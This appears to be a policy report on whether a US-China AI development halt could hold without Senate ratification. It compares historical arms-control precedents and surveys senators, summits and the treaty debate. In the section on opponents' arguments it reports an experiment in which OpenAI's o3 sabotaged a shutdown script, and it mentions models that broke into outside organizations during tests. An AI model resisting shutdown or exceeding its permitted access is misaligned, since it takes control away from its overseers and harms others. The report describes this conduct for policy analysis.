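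No sudden arms race followed. Reagan promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union had. The Senate approved the INF Treaty eighteen months after the United States deployed the 131st bomber.

### Nuclear testing since 1992

The American moratorium on nuclear tests began as a law. In 1992 Congress stopped testing for a year, allowed up to 15 further tests for safety and reliability, and banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, according to an account published by ADST (2016), which collects American diplomats' oral histories. On those terms, the legal ban lapsed when India and Pakistan tested in 1998, a year before the Senate rejected the test ban treaty, and the moratorium has depended on presidents ever since.

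Politicians have never agreed on whether Bill Clinton's signature also prevents the United States from testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Continue to Support CTBT* (1999), Trent Lott claimed that the Senate's vote had released the country from any duty as a signatory. Clinton said the treaty "still binds us" unless a president removed the American signature. Under Bush, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told the Senate that the United States would not become a party to the treaty. According to the Stimson Center, State Department lawyers later seemed to concede that the Bush administration's actions might have ended the duty. The center argues that Barack Obama's support for the treaty restored it.

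Trump's first administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification. The Heritage Foundation's *Alleged Russian Violations of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* argued that this had nearly "unsigned" the treaty and urged the government to complete the process by formally notifying the UN. The legal position may therefore have changed several times since 1999, but the United States never resumed tests, so something other than Article 18 must have restrained it.

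One likely reason is that the United States has little to gain. Experts interviewed in Losey (2025, *Experts*) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. Testing would also do diplomatic harm. The nuclear weapons expert George Perkovich explains in de Nesnera (1999, *Yearender*) that countries without nuclear weapons agreed in 1995 to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent partly because the nuclear powers promised them a test ban.

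The moratorium has looked less secure since November 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty. This put Russia in the same position as the United States, which has signed but not ratified. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the withdrawal "a significant step in the wrong direction," according to Arab News' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China said in 1999 that it was urging its legislature to ratify the treaty quickly, but China still has not ratified it.

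In October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves, so some people thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not make his meaning clear. Russia also threatened to resume testing. According to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), Trump accused both Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny.

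The major powers' nuclear testing moratorium was still in place in September 2026, when Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that American policy had put it in doubt. On September 30 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting muffled nuclear tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran the experiment, says that China conducted a muffled nuclear test in June 2020 (NNSA (2026)).

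More than six years later, the two governments still disagree about whether that test happened. The treaty's inspections cannot settle the matter because the treaty is not in force. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to American and Chinese nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

### Seabed mining

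The United States treats most of the Law of the Sea convention as customary law, but it has never accepted that mining in international waters requires permission from the International Seabed Authority. A US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine there. For decades this disagreement hardly mattered because nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially.

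In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed minerals, including those in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, applied that year for an exploration license and a commercial mining permit. NOAA has since certified its exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. Two conservation groups sued on September 30, 2026, saying that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

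The Metals Company expects a decision on its US seabed mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, 2026, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*). Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said in June that its application to explore the Pacific seabed had also passed an early stage of review (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). Critics such as James object that the American route bypasses UN protections for international waters (James, 2026, *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*).

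In November the administration also awarded its first seabed exploration leases. A company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). These leases are in American federal waters, so they do not challenge the Seabed Authority the way a permit for The Metals Company would.

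### Why countries held back

Informal restraint lasted longest when a country had little to gain by breaking it, when others could see a violation, and when a country that had held back could quickly reverse that decision. The table shows how the earlier cases and a halt on AI training compare on these three conditions.

| Restraint | Gain from breaking it | Would others notice? | Could they respond quickly? |
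|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II launcher limits | Small until 1986 | Yes | Yes, by keeping old launchers or equipping more bombers |
| SALT II limit on new missiles | Larger | They noticed, but disputed what counted as new | Only by developing new missiles |
| No nuclear tests | Small for the United States | Large tests, yes; small or muffled ones, perhaps not | Yes, though preparing a test takes time |
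| No mining outside the Seabed Authority | Small at first, now growing | Yes | By licensing their own companies |
| No large AI training runs | Possibly very large | Large data centers, yes; what the chips are doing, much less so | They could restart quickly but might not catch up |

The seabed case suggests that restraint depends most on what a country stands to gain by abandoning it. Nobody can mine the ocean floor commercially in secret, and the United States isn't trying to. Being seen did little to restrain its government once it wanted the minerals.

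### Would an AI halt hold without ratification?

How much a country would gain by breaking an AI halt depends on what its leaders believe. If they agree with MIRI that superintelligence could kill everyone, they gain nothing by building it first. A halt could then be quite stable if Washington and Beijing both believed this and each trusted that the other did. If either government thought it could control superintelligence, the temptation to cheat would be far greater than the temptation to build a few extra bombers. More modest advances would also be profitable, so companies would have reason to push past the limits even if nobody wanted superintelligence.

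Violations would be hard to detect without the inspectors, cameras and power measurements in the MIRI draft. Intelligence agencies can look for large data centers, but from outside they would struggle to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. A breach could also happen quickly, since a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would reach the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 of them. Research on better training methods would be even harder to detect, because it may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

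An informal halt to AI training would be easy to reverse, since owners would keep their chips. This makes it less risky to join, because neither the United States nor China would have to destroy anything. But if one side trained in secret for a year, the other might discover it too late to catch up. By contrast, a few extra launchers under SALT II could not have given either side a decisive lead.

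An AI treaty would also face a problem that the older cases did not, because governments own missiles and nuclear test sites, but private companies train most leading AI models in the United States. Reagan could stay within SALT II by ordering the Navy to retire a submarine. Signing an AI treaty would not give a president the authority under American law to stop a company's training run.

Even so, a signed but unratified halt could plausibly buy time. The pledges on SALT II kept its main limits in place for more than seven years after the signing, and the nuclear testing moratorium has lasted 34 years. Even two or three years could be valuable if AI researchers need time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, or if governments need time to build a verification system.

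Article 18 might also have more force for an AI treaty than it usually does. Bradley's narrow reading forbids acts that would ruin the bargain before ratification. Building superintelligence would do that, because a later vote to ratify could not undo it. A training run slightly above the ceiling probably would not, so the duty would cover the worst violation but not the smaller steps leading up to it.

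The two governments could go further and agree to apply parts of the treaty provisionally, before ratification. Rydberg explains that such provisions are binding under international law, unlike the rest of a pending treaty. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, its signatories set up a commission to prepare for inspections, and the United States and China could do the same for an AI inspection body. But senators would object if a president used provisional application to impose a halt they had not approved, and either country could end provisional application by giving notice that it did not intend to join the treaty.

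The 1992 testing law is a safer model. Congress could ban large training runs for as long as China also held back. Such a law would need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 senators rather than 67. It would bind American companies directly, but China would have to impose its own ban, and the United States would still need some way to verify it.

A halt based on signatures and pledges would probably work best for large, known data centers and worst for secret research, much as SALT II restrained the number of launchers better than the design of missiles. It might hold for a few years if both governments feared superintelligence. But SALT II's limits were only meant to last through 1985, while the MIRI halt might have to last for decades, under several presidents, any of whom could end the American commitment with a letter.

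## Where do senators stand on limiting AI with China?

Senators have never voted on whether to limit AI by agreement with China. The closest they have come to showing support is a September 2026 letter in which 17 Democrats urged President Donald Trump to seek an AI agreement with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. No Republican signed it. Some Republicans want the government to test advanced AI, or want companies to be able to shut it down, but many senators in both parties also want to keep the United States ahead of China. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax, and his talks with Xi have so far not limited what either country may build.

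### The Senate that meets in January

As a result of the November 2026 midterm elections, the Democratic caucus will grow from 47 Senate seats to 56 in January 2027, and Republicans will have 44. If the whole caucus supported a treaty, the treaty would need 11 Republican votes instead of 20.

Democrats will also control the floor schedule and the Foreign Relations Committee, so a Republican chairman could no longer stall a treaty as Jesse Helms did with the test ban. The committee's senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, did not run for reelection. Chris Coons of Delaware is next in seniority and may become chairman. He is a China hawk but doesn't oppose talking to Beijing. After Trump met Xi in May 2026, Shaheen, Coons and eight other Democrats on the committee complained that Trump had achieved little, but they called dialogue between the two countries "important to maintain"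 in the *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*, published by Senator Merkley's office. Two of the ten, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, later signed the letter to Trump.

Among the Republicans with a record on AI, Thom Tillis of North Carolina is retiring. John Thune, John Barrasso, Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Rand Paul were not up for election in 2026, so they should still be in the Senate in January.

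The new senators' positions are harder to judge because they took no part in the Senate's AI votes, bills and letters of 2025 and 2026. For now, party is the main guide to how they would vote on a treaty, but not a very reliable one, since most sitting Democrats did not sign the letter either.

### A 99–1 vote on state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for ten years. Cruz had championed the provision, but he voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Tillis cast the only vote to keep it.

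Almost no senator, then, wanted to be on record as shielding AI companies from state laws. But senators agreed less than the margin suggests, as Cruz's vote shows. Many Republicans also had reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as protecting children online and defending states' powers. An AI halt treaty would move decisions about AI to Washington and partly to an international council. A senator who voted in 2025 to leave those decisions with the states could oppose the treaty on the same principle.

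### Bills to test, switch off or ban advanced AI

Sponsoring a bill is politically riskier for a senator than signing a letter, because opponents can attack the bill's text. Senators from both parties have sponsored bills about the dangers of advanced AI, but only one of the bills below would stop its development in the United States.

| Bill | Senate sponsors | What it would do | Would it limit how powerful AI becomes? |
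|---|---|---|---|
| Testing program | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Not directly |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a shutdown switch | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I) | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development | Yes |
| Chip tracking | Cotton (R), with support from both parties | Require location tracking on advanced chips | No |
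| Chipmaking equipment | Ricketts (R), Schumer (D), Risch (R), Kim (D) | Press allies to stop selling equipment to rivals | Only abroad |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that recent attacks by swarms of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

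Hawley's support matters because he is a conservative who accepts that people could lose control of AI and that the government should do something about it. But he described the bill modestly, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The testing program does not commit Hawley to stopping anything, but it might help a treaty later, because it would give the government people who know how to examine advanced models, and its findings might change some senators' minds.

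A simpler bill from Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a "kill switch" controlled by the company rather than the government. He warned that AI able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape human control. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. That one objection was enough to block the request, so no other senator had to take a position, although the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes it sound like a decision by the whole chamber.

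Paul did not dismiss the danger, but he argued that Congress should understand the technology before regulating it. He asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch in software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The exchange is a bad sign for the MIRI draft. If Paul found a shutdown switch too broad a requirement, he would probably object far more strongly to a halt. Even Kennedy said he wanted to balance innovation and public safety, and his proposed switch would let companies keep building stronger models.

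Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, goes much further. In September 2026 he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Greg Casar sponsored in the House. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) explains that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of the Senate's proposals, this bill comes closest to the domestic law that an AI halt treaty would need.

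Before the May summit, Sanders proposed that the United States and China share technical information, set safety standards and consider "AI redlines." He raised the possibility of restricting superintelligent AI that nobody could control, and compared the talks to Cold War nuclear agreements, according to MeriTalk. His views are the closest of any senator's to the treaty. But he is also one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, so his support was never in much doubt and is little evidence of what the Republicans who would decide the outcome think.

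### Keeping chips from China

The parties cooperate most closely on bills and resolutions to hold China back. In November 2025 Coons introduced a resolution on keeping American "primacy in artificial intelligence" and restricting sales of the chips that leading models require. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, one of the most hawkish Republicans, cosponsored it, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

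Other measures would have legal force. Cotton's bill would require advanced chips to have location tracking and exporters to report any chips that were diverted or tampered with. A House committee approved a similar version 42–0 in March 2026. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has a bill to stop allied countries from selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversary nations. If the allies did not cooperate, American export rules would apply to their companies. Republicans agreed to add both measures to the annual defense bill, but that bill was stuck until after the elections, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied to keep Cotton's bill out.

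Cotton's bill would help with a treaty in one respect, because its chip-tracking requirement would build part of the MIRI draft's monitoring system under American law before any negotiation began. But Cotton wants tracking to keep chips out of China, while the treaty would use it to monitor both American and Chinese data centers.

The chip measures are otherwise a bad sign for a treaty. Their sponsors want the United States to win the AI race, which the treaty would end. The draft also has a presumption in favor of chip sales between members, the opposite of what Cotton and Ricketts want. Many Democrats would find it just as hard to accept. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said in September that Trump was giving China "the technology it needs to win the AI race." In October 2025, before an earlier Trump–Xi meeting, Senate Democrats wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was a fundamental threat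 and urged Trump not to negotiate away national security. They were objecting to trading chips for a better trade deal, not to a bargain over AI safety, but an opponent of the treaty could quote the letter against them.

Some senators who take a hard line on China also want an agreement with it. In May 2026 Coons and Ricketts led a resolution on China sponsored by seven Democrats and nine Republicans. Its message to Trump before the summit was to "remember who Xi Jinping and the PRC are" (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). Duckworth was one of the sponsors, and four months later she signed the letter seeking an AI agreement with Xi. Elizabeth Warren also signed the letter, and the same day she appeared beside Schumer to demand tighter controls on chips. These positions are consistent if a senator wants to bargain with China from a position of strength, much as some senators supported both new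 missiles and arms control in 1979.

The nine Republican sponsors included Cruz, Tillis, Todd Young of Indiana and Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee. None of them has done what Duckworth did.

A treaty would also face complaints about China unrelated to AI. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reported that when Xi visited in September, senators fought over religious freedom and Beijing's alleged repression of critics abroad, as well as trade and AI. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Russell Long turned against SALT II because of Soviet troops in Cuba, and any of these disputes could give a doubtful senator a similar reason to vote no.

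### The letter from 17 Democrats

Van Hollen led the letter of September 23, 2026, and 16 colleagues signed it, including Duckworth, Warren, Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. They sent it the day before Trump was due to begin talks with Xi in Washington. They asked Trump to raise AI with Xi in person and to seek a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models.

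Descriptions of the letter differ on whether it asks for a pause. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the committee's Democrats, mentions only guardrails and global standards, and the passages it quotes don't mention a pause either. IANS's fuller account, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), reports that the senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, as part of an effort to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms. Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's story, likewise describes a mutual slowdown or even a temporary pause.

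The letter therefore almost certainly mentions a pause, but as something for Trump to consider. Its main request is for common rules and a way to enforce them. Cantwell's office evidently chose to publicize the rules and leave out the pause, which suggests that at least one signer thought the pause was less popular.

The senators wanted the United States and China to develop technical ways to verify compliance, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had done this for nuclear weapons despite their hostility. They also argued that talks with China should not delay stronger safeguards at home, which would allow Congress to start regulating American companies during the negotiations.

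The letter is limited evidence of how senators would vote on a treaty. Seventeen senators signed it, about a quarter of the 67 that a treaty needs. Another 30 members of the Democratic caucus did not sign, but they weren't necessarily opposed, since some may never have seen the letter. The signers gave up nothing by asking a president of the other party to consider an idea, and they had no treaty text to defend. Some might well vote against the MIRI draft.

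Senators have raised varied concerns in other letters. In August 2026 five Democrats, who were concerned that restrictions were unpredictable rather than weak, asked the administration to explain when it would restrict an advanced model. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argues that companies and their customers need to know the rules, and that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build American models. Republican Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Trump's officials in May about the security risks of advanced AI. He praised what they were already doing and was equally concerned about competition with China, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026).

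### A Democrat calls for a pause

On December 6, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models. She also wants to stop selling powerful chips to China and to stop building new data centers (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Under her plan, Congress would set up a joint committee on AI safety modeled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946.

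Slotkin is a more useful ally for a treaty than Sanders. She comes from a swing state, presents the pause as a matter of national security, and cosponsored the Coons–Ricketts resolution on China. Her proposal for a joint committee also resembles Paul's idea of a bipartisan study, so it might attract a few Republicans. But her plan would halt development at home and keep chips from China, whereas the draft treaty would have both countries stop together and trade chips more freely. A senator can therefore support her pause and still refuse any agreement with Beijing.

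Counting Slotkin and Sanders, 19 senators have publicly raised the idea of a pause or a ban, assuming Slotkin did not sign Van Hollen's letter. That number could grow quickly, since Slotkin had not taken this position before December. Some of these senators want a pause now, but others only asked Trump to consider one.

### What leading Republicans say

Thune, the Republican leader, will probably matter more to a treaty than any other Republican, because past treaty results have closely followed the leader's position. In September 2026 he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on an AI bill that builds on their earlier one about innovation and accountability. He called the new bill the "right approach" but was not sure it would get any traction. His work on these bills makes him a moderate on regulation, at least compared with Trump, but he has not said how he would treat an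 agreement with China.

Barrasso, Thune's deputy, told Roll Call that he saw no AI proposal close to a vote. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, was helping with the Thune–Klobuchar bill and wondered whether the two parties could agree. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI favored the Commerce Committee talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself.

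Tillis rejected Trump's claim that the danger from AI was a hoax, but he wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first. Congress could then turn some of the industry's rules into law. His position shows that a Republican can take the risks of AI seriously without coming close to supporting a treaty. He will also leave the Senate before it could vote on one.

These Republicans were talking about domestic laws, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of their views on a treaty. A senator who opposes burdening American companies alone might feel differently if Chinese companies bore the same burden. In May, after Trump returned from Beijing, Semafor found that opinion on AI talks with China did not divide cleanly by party. Supporters of talks were wary of trusting China, and skeptics thought a dialogue could backfire.

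AI also seems to have been a low priority for most Republican senators. Several told Roll Call that they hardly discussed regulating it at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, when warnings from AI researchers were dominating the news. Many have probably not formed a view on a treaty with China. Supporters of such a treaty therefore have more room for persuasion than supporters of the test ban had in September 1999, when Jon Kyl already had 34 commitments to vote against it.

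### Trump's position

Trump has given little sign of wanting an AI treaty with China. On September 14, 2026, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI might threaten human existence, he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax like the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and promised that nobody would stop AI during his term. He also posted that day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

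Trump also told the United Nations that month that he rejected a global body to govern AI, because the United States was ahead and he would not stifle the technology. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

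Xi's position is hard to interpret. In his September post, Trump claimed that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. That would be compatible with a call for safety coordination if Xi means warnings and testing rather than limits.

Few Republican senators would sponsor a pause that Trump had called a scam, even if many of them privately disagreed with him. If he changed his mind, that would also have a large effect, because Republican presidents have won Senate approval for arms control treaties more easily than Democratic ones. He has a little over two years left in office.

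### Three summits and no limits

Trump has been more willing to talk to Xi about AI than his public statements suggest. They had met three times in 2026 by late November, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | What came of it on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Plans for talks between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that humans will take part in major military decisions |

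After the May meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would focus on keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors," such as terrorists and criminals. This subject suited both governments because neither would have to slow its own AI development. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

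At the three-day summit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, and hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits in November. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. Trump and Xi did not announce the slowdown or pause that Van Hollen and his colleagues had asked Trump to consider.

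*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the U.S.-China talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." The term therefore covers AI in general, including existing systems, and the name does not mean that Washington and Beijing are negotiating over superintelligence in the stricter sense.

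Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they ever negotiated a treaty, their inspectors could hardly apply a common limit without some agreement on how to test a model. A record of honest incident reports might also persuade a few senators that Beijing can keep its word.

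Afterward, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that a human being should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This new commitment restricts how armed forces use AI but not how capable it becomes. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

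BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a short item from a news aggregator, makes the outcome sound more ambitious. It also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not discuss what the word meant. The guardrails are probably just the rule on military decisions and the earlier promises to communicate, unless Bessent left something out.

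The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers overseas. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders were still friendly in person and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their tariff truce expires on January 10, which makes it a more urgent topic for that meeting than a halt to AI.

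## Who would campaign for and against an AI halt treaty, and with what arguments?

The Senate has no AI treaty before it, so no ratification campaign has begun, but the likely sides have been arguing in public since 2025. Defense analysts who distrust arms control would oppose a halt, and so would much of the AI industry. A few nonprofits want a halt, as do some scientists, religious leaders and populist conservatives. Several heads of leading AI companies have called for slower development without supporting a general halt. Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about advanced AI, but the nuclear test ban was more popular in 1999 than stopping AI is now.

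### The arguments against a treaty

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) contains most of the objections to AI arms control that senators would hear. The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that works mainly on nuclear weapons and deterrence, published it in July 2026. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

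Dodge and Hochberg think AI poses risks. They cite an experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of advanced AI is extremely important. But they want the United States and its allies to do it by keeping chips, chipmaking tools and expertise from China, while American companies develop AI as fast as they can.

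#### China would cheat

Their main argument is that a treaty would bind only one side. American courts and agencies would enforce it as law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. They say Beijing favors AI arms control because it plans to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg compare China to the Soviet Union during the Cold War and to interwar Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles while other governments knew and did nothing.

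Opponents of SALT II also argued that the Soviet Union acted in bad faith, and this argument lost the treaty at least one vote, Russell Long's. The same argument barely reduced support for the INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan had negotiated.

The Soviet record is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge. Under SALT II, Moscow kept to the limits on things American intelligence could count and exploited the vaguer limits. That is a reason to write an AI treaty around chips and computation, as the MIRI draft mostly does, but it gives little reassurance about secret research. Supporters could add that Chinese leaders have no interest in building something that might kill them too, but this would reassure only senators who think those leaders believe in the danger.

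#### The United States would give up its lead

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. This assumes that China would not stop. If both countries stopped, the gap would stay the same, and the United States would keep its better models and larger stock of chips. It would give up the bigger lead it might have built later, along with the profits.

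Dodge and Hochberg also warn that agreements can spread a technology instead of containing it. Their example is Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful uses. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programs. The same concern applies to the MIRI draft, because it would make chip sales to China easier. Reagan similarly objected to the technology transfers in the Law of the Sea convention, and dropping them in 1994 did not persuade the Senate to approve the convention.

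The argument about the American lead in AI is mostly new. Critics of SALT II complained that it left the United States behind in heavy missiles. The American lead in nuclear testing has been a reason not to resume tests, since other countries would learn more from them than the United States would. Supporters of an AI halt could try to make the same case, but it is harder to make about a technology that is still improving quickly.

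#### Nobody could verify it

Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can serve a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist on the same day with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that inspections and ceilings cannot work for AI. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of their paper from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them.

It is a good argument against a treaty on how people use AI, but the MIRI draft mainly limits training, which takes thousands of chips in buildings with large power supplies. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan depends on controlling the same chips, and they call hardware the most visible input that the United States could deny to China. They also admit that the controls have gaps. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven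 Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These cases count against both their plan and a treaty.

The United States can refuse to sell chips on its own, but it would still need China's permission to inspect a Chinese data center. And nobody has a convincing way to check whether a few researchers are working on better training methods.

Doubts about verification kept John Glenn, a Democrat who hoped to support SALT II, from committing to it. Richard Lugar voted against the test ban partly because of such doubts. But the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification measures of its own, by 95 votes to 0.

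#### An international body would overrule American law

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see it as an attempt to create a body in which Beijing writes the rules, and they call international AI governance "an attack vector." A senator could object more simply that, under a treaty like the MIRI draft, officials whom Americans cannot vote out would help decide what American scientists may study.

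Supporters would answer that the United States could veto any new rule, and that Congress would have to pass the laws that bind American companies. Supporters of the Law of the Sea convention made a similar argument about the Seabed Authority, where the United States would have had a veto over the most important decisions, but it didn't work. Sovereignty was the central complaint in the letter that 31 Republican senators signed in 2012, and no other argument on this list has such a clear record of stopping a treaty.

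#### The companies want protection from competitors

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump and a former White House AI czar, had called a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture." He meant that the company was using regulation for its own benefit. Some House Republicans share the suspicion. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Brad Knott of North Carolina, who distrusts big businesses that want "to leverage big government to suppress competition." Troy Downing of Montana said that any executive predicting doom could stop the work at his or her own company, "so there's something else going on there."

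The answer to Downing is that a company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to rivals that carried on. Sacks's charge is harder to dismiss. It fits a licensing system, which large companies can afford and small ones can't, better than a halt, which would stop the large companies' most valuable work. But under a halt, people could keep using existing models and nobody could train a better one, so whichever companies were ahead when the treaty took effect might stay ahead for as long as it lasted.

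This argument is new in a treaty fight. The chemical industry's support helped the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and didn't embarrass the treaty's other supporters. Support from AI companies would be less welcome. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the people who run these companies.

### Who wants a halt

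MIRI is the most committed advocate. It argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, that companies and governments racing each other will build one anyway, and that neither the United States nor China will stop unless it can see the other stopping. Its case grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had broken into outside organizations during tests. Opponents can cite the same events as a reason to keep building more capable AI. Dodge and Hochberg write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one.

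The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, has the broadest coalition. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Earlier that year, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez had urged Trump in a letter to develop useful AI tools but not autonomous machines smarter than people.

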